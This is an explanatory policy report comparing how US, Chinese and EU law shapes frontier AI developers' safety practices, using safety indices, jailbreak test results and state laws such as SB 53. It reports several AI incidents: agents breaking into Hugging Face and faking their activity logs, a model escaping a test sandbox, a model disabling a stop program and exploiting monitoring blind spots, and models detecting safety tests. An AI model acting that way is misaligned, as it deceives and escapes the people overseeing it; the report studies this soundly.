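# Does a developer's home-country legal system make its frontier AI safer?

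## The claim that democracies make AI developers safer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build it, nearly all of them American or Chinese. A developer is the company or institute that trains a model, and its home country's law determines who can sue it, what journalists may publish about it, which officials may inspect its computers and what happens to employees who disclose information about it. Many people in AI policy think these rules affect safety, and that the most capable AI should come from a democracy, where courts, reporters and regulators can hold its developer to account.

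Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest recent statement of this view in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It argues that the political system in which people create the most advanced AI shapes the rules and norms for developing and using it, and that these help determine whether the technology is safe, whose security it protects and whose interests it serves. Anthropic concludes that responsibility for those rules and norms should rest with democratically elected governments. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and democracies set the rules. In the other, the two countries are nearly level and authoritarian governments shape the norms. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants Washington to hold back, which is a reason to read the paper with some care. It published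 the paper on 14 May 2026, the day President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, and the timing was deliberate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

Anthropic does not explain how a democracy would make a developer more careful, and it never names courts, newspapers or liability as the means. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes a little closer to an explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that AI's risks depend on the people who build it and "the societies that govern it". But he then asks for new legislation on five points: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. This suggests that he does not think American law already provides all of these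 safeguards.

Less official sources do suggest a mechanism. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 internet forum discussion, someone who is neither American nor Chinese asked why AI under the US government should turn out better than AI under the Chinese Communist Party. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) One commenter replied that censorship makes the world less likely to hear about warning shots, meaning small failures that reveal a larger danger, and listed voters, a free press, the judiciary and nonprofit groups as checks on a reckless project. Another pointed to employees who had left OpenAI in protest over safety, and asked whether anyone at a Chinese developer had done the same. A sceptic answered that the top companies publish little wherever they are, so they are "equally opaque". These are forum comments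 with little data behind them, but they contain a version of the claim that could be tested against evidence.

The official version has drawn sharper criticism. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects to presenting only two futures, one democratic and one authoritarian. He accepts that AI surveillance is a worry, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world.

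### Four meanings of "safer"

Part of the trouble is that people on both sides use "safer" for different things. At least four are in play:

- fewer accidents and less loss of control, which means AI systems acting against their developer's intentions in ways the developer cannot readily stop;
- less misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers;
- less abuse by the developer's own government;
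- faster correction of mistakes, of whatever kind.

Anthropic's strongest argument concerns government abuse. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove that need. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). This is a serious argument about who should hold powerful AI, but it gives no reason to expect an American company to keep better control of its own systems.

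American and Chinese developers both had failures of control in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admits that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a closed test environment) of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

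The evidence on misuse by outsiders is mixed, although at first it seems to favour American developers. Anthropic cites tests in which Chinese models refused far fewer dangerous requests, and Chinese developers often release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify to remove the safeguards. But open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

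The hardest part of the claim to judge is whether democracies are better at correcting course. A commenter in the forum discussion noted that American voters can change their government's direction every four years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years, which is the length of one presidential term.

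A country can do well on one meaning of "safer" and badly on another. China could in principle contain runaway AI better than the United States while its government uses obedient AI to repress people. The goals can even conflict. Amodei ranks AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, but the state best able to restrain a company is also well placed to commandeer it. Both goals also assume that somebody can control such a system at all, which a commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 forum post, called "a big if". If nobody can, the builder's nationality matters much less.

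### The rival claim

A state that can halt a company overnight, without a court case, may control dangerous AI better than one that has to sue. Lily Kuo of The New York Times said in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible.

The case for administrative control deserves more respect than it usually gets in Washington. A lawsuit normally requires someone who has been harmed or is about to be, along with evidence that a court will accept, and it often takes years. Officials can issue an administrative order on suspicion alone, before any harm occurs. They can also act on dangers that no statute specifically anticipated, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. Executives who know that the state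 can quickly shut their company down have a reason to be careful, even if it never does.

Chinese regulators have also considered the danger of losing control of AI. The Straits Times traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework did not rule out that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version included the risk of a sudden leap in machine intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These documents are evidence that regulators intend to address the danger, but not that they do so effectively, since neither the frameworks nor Kuo's scenario gives an example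 of a regulator stopping a dangerous frontier model.

The rival claim faces three objections. First, officials can only halt what they know about, and a manager who expects detention for an accident has a strong reason to hide it. In the forum discussion, a commenter recalled how the Chinese authorities suppressed information about the origins of COVID-19. Second, an order to a company can't recall open weights that other people have already downloaded. Third, effective governance is not good in itself, as the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*: "Everything depends on what it governs for." A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 exchange among China specialists, describes innovation as Xi's top economic priority and political stability as his top security priority. A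 government with those priorities might stop a chatbot that criticises the Party much sooner than a model that helps with cyberattacks.

The rival claim also overstates the contrast, because the US government does not always have to sue either. It put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a report that accompanied *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models. The remaining difference is that an American company can challenge such an order before an independent judge.

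### Three legal systems in outline

Risse compares the United States, China and the European Union on three conditions: the practical power to make and enforce rules for developers, a large share of the technology, and a commitment to rights that binds both the state and the market. He finds that none meets more than two. He is writing about human rights rather than accidents, but the comparison is still useful.

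The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London, under an American parent), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Congress, federal agencies and the fifty states can all make rules, and much of the law that binds AI is older law on subjects such as health records, credit and consumer fraud. Presidents fill gaps with executive orders, which their successors can rescind. An order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump rescinded it within days of taking office in January 2025. By June 2026, after Mythos had alarmed officials, his administration had issued its own order, which provides for 30 days of voluntary oversight before release.

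The claim about democracies depends mostly on two features of the American system. One is pre-trial discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. The other is the First Amendment, which gives the press unusually strong protection when it publishes what a company or the government would like to keep secret, though it also gives developers an argument against laws that force them to publish information. Most injury claims are brought under state law, and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) argues that complying with a future federal regime should not give developers immunity from those claims.

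China's main developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai, Baidu and Huawei. They operate in a party-state, where the Communist Party has authority over ministries, courts and newspapers. Control is mostly administrative. Officials issue approvals, warnings and orders, and summon companies, which have little chance of beating them in court. A ChinaFile contributor notes that the Chinese government has issued dozens of binding and nonbinding documents on generative AI, while the United States relies on markets, lawsuits and existing agencies. Chinese courts do enforce some legal protections. One in Hangzhou ordered compensation for a quality-control supervisor whose employer had dismissed him after AI took over much of his work. But Risse argues that legal protections in China last only until they conflict with Party control, and that no institution can defend them then.

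The European Union has the most ambitious AI rules but the fewest frontier developers, of which France's Mistral is the best known. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts strict duties on others according to risk. Lawmakers added the provisions on general-purpose models late, and Risse finds them less developed than the rest of the act. European courts are independent and the press is largely free, but the most important AI companies are based elsewhere.

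That last fact requires a distinction between two kinds of legal power. A developer's home jurisdiction is the country whose courts and government have direct power over its offices, staff and computers. A market jurisdiction is a country whose law binds the developer because it offers its model there. The United States is Anthropic's home jurisdiction and could restrict the export of its Mythos model. The EU is one of Anthropic's markets and can set terms for what the company sells to Europeans. But when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it said the model was too dangerous for public release and chose the early users itself, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited weeks for an invitation. A market jurisdiction can keep a product out, but it has much less power over a model that the developer keeps at home, or over how the developer trained it.

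Open weights make it harder to tie a model to one country's legal system, because a company in one country can offer a model trained in another. The American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Ding points out in ChinAI. Perplexity is subject to American law, but the people who trained the model are in China.

### Four steps of accountability

Whatever the country, a law or a newspaper changes a developer's behaviour only if something like the following happens.

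1. Detection: somebody notices that a model or a practice is dangerous.
2. Disclosure: the knowledge reaches people outside the developer who can act on it, such as a regulator, a court or the public.
3. Sanction: those people impose a cost, for instance a fine, damages, an order or the loss of customers.
4. Correction: the developer changes its conduct.

Each step depends on the one before it, so weaknesses compound. Even superb courts do little if nobody outside the company learns that anything went wrong. As an illustration, if each of the four steps succeeded half the time once the previous one had succeeded, the process would correct one problem in sixteen. At 90 percent per step, it would still miss about a third.

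Developers can also correct themselves early because they expect the later steps, and this may be much of the law's value. Their response should depend on their legal exposure, which is the penalties, damages and orders they could face, weighted by how likely these are. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a billion-dollar judgment is an exposure of ten million dollars, which a company that spends billions on computing can ignore. A large maximum fine is therefore weak evidence that the law changes what developers do. Better evidence is a case in which a developer delayed a release, added a safeguard or dropped a practice because of its legal exposure.

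Different actors can carry out the four steps in different countries. In China, a developer may report a problem to an official and receive an order in response, without the public hearing of it. That could well fix the one model, but other developers and foreign governments would learn nothing from the mistake. In the Mythos case, Anthropic detected and disclosed the problem itself, the US government restricted exports, and the company added safeguards. All four steps seem to have happened within a few months in a democracy, and the sanction was the kind of administrative order that proponents of the rival claim credit to Beijing.

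## How developers' safety practices differ by country

Some researchers count or grade what developers publish about safety, and others test how easily they can make the developers' models misbehave. The leading American developers do better than most Chinese ones on both measures, but results vary so much between companies that a national average can mislead.

### What developers publish

Developers publish two main kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is released with a particular model and describes that model's tests and safeguards. Without these documents outsiders have little to check, though neither proves that a developer is careful.

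According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the California technology research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those 31 had such results at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 had some disclosure, which SemiAnalysis presumably could not match to a specific model.

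SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so these dismal numbers can't establish a gap between countries. The count is also very broad. It covers 857 releases from nine companies, or about 95 each, so most must be small, specialised or intermediate versions, and it starts before ChatGPT existed. Google, Meta and Microsoft release plenty of minor models too, and a fair American figure would have to include all of them. The 3.6 percent can't be fairly compared with the system cards for Claude or GPT, because those cover only a few flagship models.

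Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare countries directly in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, though they examine products rather than developers. They recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, using public documents and some correspondence with the companies, and had two native Chinese speakers check for safety frameworks published only in Mandarin. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's had a published safety framework. Fifteen of the 30 agents had one, which implies 14 of the 25 from elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight safety questions, while Moonshot's agent had information on one.

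Developers outside China also commonly publish no results from internal safety tests. In the same data, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results, including at least 20 of the 25 non-Chinese agents. Many of these are office products that run on another company's model, so they are poor proxies for frontier developers. The companies that do publish are mostly a few large American ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* compares the safety practices of nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower policies and plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, then graded each developer on the US university scale, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic scored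 highest, with 2.66 (C+). The three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored between 0.47 and 0.88.

Some indicators favour companies that already take part in Western discussions of AI safety. Developers get credit for reporting to a G7 scheme, signing the EU's code of practice, endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and answering the institute's own survey. Five developers returned the survey, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. Careless companies may also ignore surveys, or not answering may itself lower a company's score. It is impossible to tell which from the grades alone.

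### How the models behave

Testing the models avoids some of these problems, because testers can enter dangerous requests without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, reported on DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from that May. When CAISI staff used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

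CAISI had an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. But a gap of 86 points is too wide to attribute to bias alone, and anyone who doubts the figure can repeat the test because DeepSeek's weights are public. The larger problem is that the result is out of date, because DeepSeek has replaced R1-0528 several times. The test also covered only one Chinese developer.

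Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems, tested a wider group. Its commercial interest is in showing that models need checking, whichever country they come from. It tried to jailbreak Claude 4.5, GPT-4.5 and five Chinese models, and TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the share of attempts that each one resisted:

| Model | Developer | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
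| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax (China) | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (US) | 97% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | DeepSeek (China) | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba (China) | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot (China) | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba (China) | 32% |

MiniMax and Moonshot are both subject to Chinese law, but in Holistic AI's tests MiniMax matched Claude and Moonshot scored 58 points lower. Alibaba's two models scored 52 points apart. The developer's country does not explain these gaps between Chinese models. However, all four of the weaker developers' models are Chinese, and neither American model scored badly, although Holistic AI tested no model from xAI or Meta.

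More recent tests go beyond rude or dangerous requests. In October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group reported on DeepSeek's latest model, which had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. The model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in the monitoring and, on long tasks, obey deceptive instructions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) describes how a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. Both groups work in China, and both published unfavourable findings about AI models, including one from a celebrated Chinese company. This suggests that outsiders can learn about the dangers of Chinese AI from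 Chinese researchers as well as from foreigners.

All such tests are becoming less reliable as models learn to detect them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect when they are being evaluated. Some American models can do this too. A model that behaves well only during tests will score better than it deserves, so comparisons between countries depend partly on how well each country's models detect tests.

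### Differences within one country

American developers differ in how careful they are despite being under the same law, which suggests that home-country law does not largely determine a developer's level of care. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

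No company scored well. Anthropic's framework came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Part of the score covers governance, meaning who decides about risk, who can challenge those decisions and who audits the result. On governance, Anthropic scored 49 percent, OpenAI 35, Amazon 21, Meta 15, Google DeepMind 12 and Magic, a small American developer, 10. Anthropic's governance score was about five times Magic's, although both companies are American.

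The Emirati company G42 came third overall with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, although the United Arab Emirates is an absolute monarchy. This result may deserve less weight because SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework.

No Chinese company appears in the ranking because none had published a framework. Z.ai (then called Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI had promised one at the 2024 Seoul summit, but Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. France's Mistral and the American company Inflection AI also promised frameworks but did not publish them.

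Stelling and colleagues stress that a framework is only a promise, and xAI's conduct shows how little such a promise can guarantee. The company committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card. An early draft of its framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer included the thresholds from the draft.

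The next table puts the two sets of scores side by side.

| Developer | Home country | Safety index, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) | Framework, 2025 | Governance part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | 33% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent) | 2.01 | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | 21% | 15% |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | 16% | 16% |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | none published | – |
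| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | none published | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | none published | – |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | none published | – |

The five American developers average 1.78 on the index, about a C-, and the three Chinese developers average 0.74, about a D-. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is 2.01 points, almost twice the 1.04-point gap between the two countries' averages.

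By one measure, country accounts for about 43 percent of the variation among the eight American and Chinese scores, and differences between companies in the same country account for the other 57 percent. The squared distances of the scores from their overall average of 1.39 add up to 4.72. Replacing each score with its country's average gives a sum of 2.04, which is about 43 percent of that total.

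A company's nationality is therefore somewhat related to its score. Of the 56 possible groups of three among the eight companies, only 3 average as low as the Chinese group. But the American lead comes mostly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Without them, the American average is 0.99, only a quarter of a point above the Chinese average. xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. In the part of the index on current harms, which includes standard safety benchmarks, user privacy and the handling of incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F. Eight companies are too few for a more elaborate analysis, and the institute chose them for their prominence, so these results apply only to the companies in the table.

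The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) plausibly explains the spread. It argues that without a common regulatory floor, a few motivated companies adopt stronger controls while others neglect basic safeguards. On this account, American law has mostly left safety practices to each company, and Anthropic's good marks reflect a voluntary choice that xAI did not have to make.

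Mistral came last of the nine developers, even though it is based in the EU, where the AI Act sets strict rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, its leaders "consistently" downplay frontier risk, and the company has no published framework. Its ranking counts against the expectation that strict rules produce careful developers, but the example of one fairly small company can't show that European law fails.

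### Chinese developers' steps in autumn 2026

The index grades use evidence from before June 2026, and Chinese practice changed noticeably in the following months. The clearest example is Tencent, the company behind WeChat. When Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model on 4 November, it promised to release the weights and a system card within days. Both appeared on 20 November. The card describes how Tencent tested the model, what it found and which risks remain, according to *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026), a report on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). The card is 81 pages long and includes evaluations of frontier risks by outside organisations, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company.

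*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research. This is a real change in the product, but the card came late, 16 days after the launch and about 12 weeks after a preview version. SemiAnalysis's count would therefore include Hy4 among the models with published results, but not among the few that had them at launch.

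Thorbecke reports that Moonshot similarly reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. Moonshot gave up some performance for safety, which is a kind of evidence that a policy document can't provide. Thorbecke gives no test scores, so it is unclear how much performance it gave up.

Thorbecke lists three more steps. DeepSeek commissioned an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Z.ai carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed, although a company may also keep a model closed simply to charge for it. Her opinion column gives little detail on any of these steps, so it is hard to tell how demanding the reviews were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

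The Chinese government may well have prompted these developments. In July, officials began work on a state-led safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) links the benchmark to worries about leaked data and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In September, the government issued a third version of its AI safety framework, which covers loss of control, and officials have since announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI. In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

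The dates rule out some of the simpler explanations. *Qiushi* published its warning after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and Tencent launched Hy4, so it can't have caused either decision. The SemiAnalysis count reached the press on 9 October, two weeks before K3.1 Pro came out, which probably left too little time to rework the model. 爱范儿's *实测混元Hy4 Preview* (2026), a review on a Chinese technology site, mentions that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August. That was before the September framework, though the company may have decided later how to release the weights.

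Pressure also came from abroad. The newsletter Inferential Gap argues that American AI leaders heavily shaped the thinking of Tang Jie, Z.ai's co-founder, who cites delayed releases in the United States and warnings from the heads of American developers. If so, Chinese developers may be copying American practice without being subject to American law. A company may also act early because it expects a law, so the planned Chinese legislation could have had an effect before it was written. No developer says in these sources that it changed a model because of a particular rule, so the motive can only be inferred.

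### Other explanations for the gap

Even if the gap in average scores between American and Chinese developers is real, their different legal systems may not be the cause. The developers differ in many other ways, several of which could produce the same gap.

Developers' safety practices may also differ because their models differ in capability. A developer whose model can't write a working cyberattack has little reason to build elaborate defences against one. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). American developers became much more cautious about release once their models could find serious flaws in widely used software. If greater capability makes developers more cautious, Chinese developers should take similar precautions when their models reach the same level,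 whatever their law requires. Moonshot's decision to reduce its model's cyber capabilities would fit this, since a developer has no reason to weaken a skill that its model barely has.

The delay can't explain everything. In July 2026, Z.ai and Alibaba had a D- and DeepSeek an F on the Future of Life Institute's index. Those grades are lower than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI (C+) and Google DeepMind (C) had more than half a year earlier, in the winter 2025 edition. xAI doesn't fit the explanation either, because it builds powerful models and its grade fell from a D to an F over the same period.

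Money and computing power also matter. In August 2026 a senior Tencent executive, Tang Daosheng, admitted that a severe shortage of computing power had slowed the company's model training, 爱范儿 reports. China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and American export controls on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to mass-produce its own, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. A company that can barely train its next model will be tempted to test it less. That would be an effect of American trade law, not of China's own courts or limits on the press. The shortage also wouldn't excuse a company from publishing the results of tests it has already run, since publishing takes very little money or computing power.

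Chinese developers and Mistral release open weights much more often than the three American leaders do. A developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close an abuser's account when a model runs on its own computers, but it loses these tools when it gives away the weights. It then has fewer safeguards to describe in a system card and fewer to earn marks for. Developers also earn marks in the index for protecting their safeguards against fine-tuning (further training by users), which is very hard to do for open weights. A better comparison would be between Chinese and American open-weight models of similar ability.

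Developers also have different customers, and part of the American lead in paperwork may come from selling to demanding businesses. Banks, hospitals and large companies usually ask a supplier for proof that it handles their data securely, and they can require this by contract without a regulator's help. Staufer and colleagues found that such certificates are more common among AI agents than safety frameworks. Of the 30 agents, ten had no documented framework, but only five had no documented certificate. One of the five Chinese agents had a certificate. However, these customers mostly want data security and are unlikely to ask whether a model would resist being shut down, so this explanation works better for certificates than for the tests that matter most to frontier safety.

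Finally, some developers test their models and keep the results to themselves. The system card for DeepSeek's v3.2 model contained no pre-release safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concludes that the company did not appear to have done any, but may have run some privately. The public certainly hears little about some of the testing done in China. CAICT, a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in July 2025, and its tests have identified serious risks. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Companies must also put public AI services through a security assessment and register them with the internet regulator. A count of published results leaves out all of this, as well as private tests by American companies. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this omission could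 make a cautious but secretive developer look worse than it is.

A private test can be as useful to a developer's engineers as a published one, although outsiders cannot check whether the company acted on the results. If developers in one country publish fewer test results than those in another, that is therefore strong evidence that they disclose less, but weaker evidence that they build their models less carefully.

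The law may still be part of the explanation, and in China it may raise developers' scores. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If so, these companies' voluntary efforts are weaker than their grades suggest, and a simple comparison of averages would understate the effect of Chinese law.

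Isolating the effect of law requires a case in which the law changes while other factors stay roughly the same, or in which a rule covers some developers but not others. The index offers one suggestive example. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. xAI's decision to do so is hard to attribute to a safety-minded culture. During the same period, however, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development if their models came close to a dangerous threshold.

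## Rules that apply before a model is released

The deadlines that seem to have prompted xAI to act come from rules that have mostly taken effect since August 2025. To see what these rules require, suppose a San Francisco company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model called Heron, using 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. It uses Heron internally for a few months, then launches it in the United States and Europe. A company of the same size in Hangzhou builds an identical model. Neither company needs official approval to start training, but their later duties differ a good deal.

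### Heron in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Heron's developer meets both thresholds.

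The act requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework on ten topics. These include how it decides that a capability could be catastrophic, which safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects the model's weights. "Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act doesn't prescribe any specific test or pass mark, and it doesn't give any official the power to prevent a model's release. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high and still comply. It could also loosen them later, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

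Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Before the law, a framework was only a promise. However, the fines also give companies a reason to promise less.

While its engineers use Heron internally, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This duty matters because a model can do harm long before it is released.

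Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report at or before launch. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If none took part, the developer can comply by stating that. A system card counts as a transparency report if it is published by the same deadline. Tencent published its Hy4 system card 16 days after launch, which would have been too late for a large developer under SB 53.

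If something goes badly wrong, the developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals or tampers with the weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
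- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Disclosure is one of the four steps of accountability, and SB 53 requires much more of it to the state than to the public.

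The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Heron's developer earns that much in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit would embarrass the company, but the fine alone is too small to explain much caution.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Under the act, Heron's developer would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

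Illinois has the same reporting deadline and the same fines. Its law, SB 315, also starts to take effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, a large developer must then hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows its framework, and must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires these audits. Because the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own framework, a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

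Illinois also comes closest to a registration system. KPMG notes that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, which mainly covers who owns the company. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The three laws have become a template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks, and lists a similar bill in Michigan. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator set the tests and update them every few months.

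### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, Fortune). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

A harder test of SB 53 followed in the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. But the incident may have fallen under the law's deception category, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking, not of deception.

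Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the committee that held the hearing, went further, saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark suggests that seven months after the law took effect, the legislators responsible for it could not tell whether companies were complying, though it is not evidence that companies are breaking the law.

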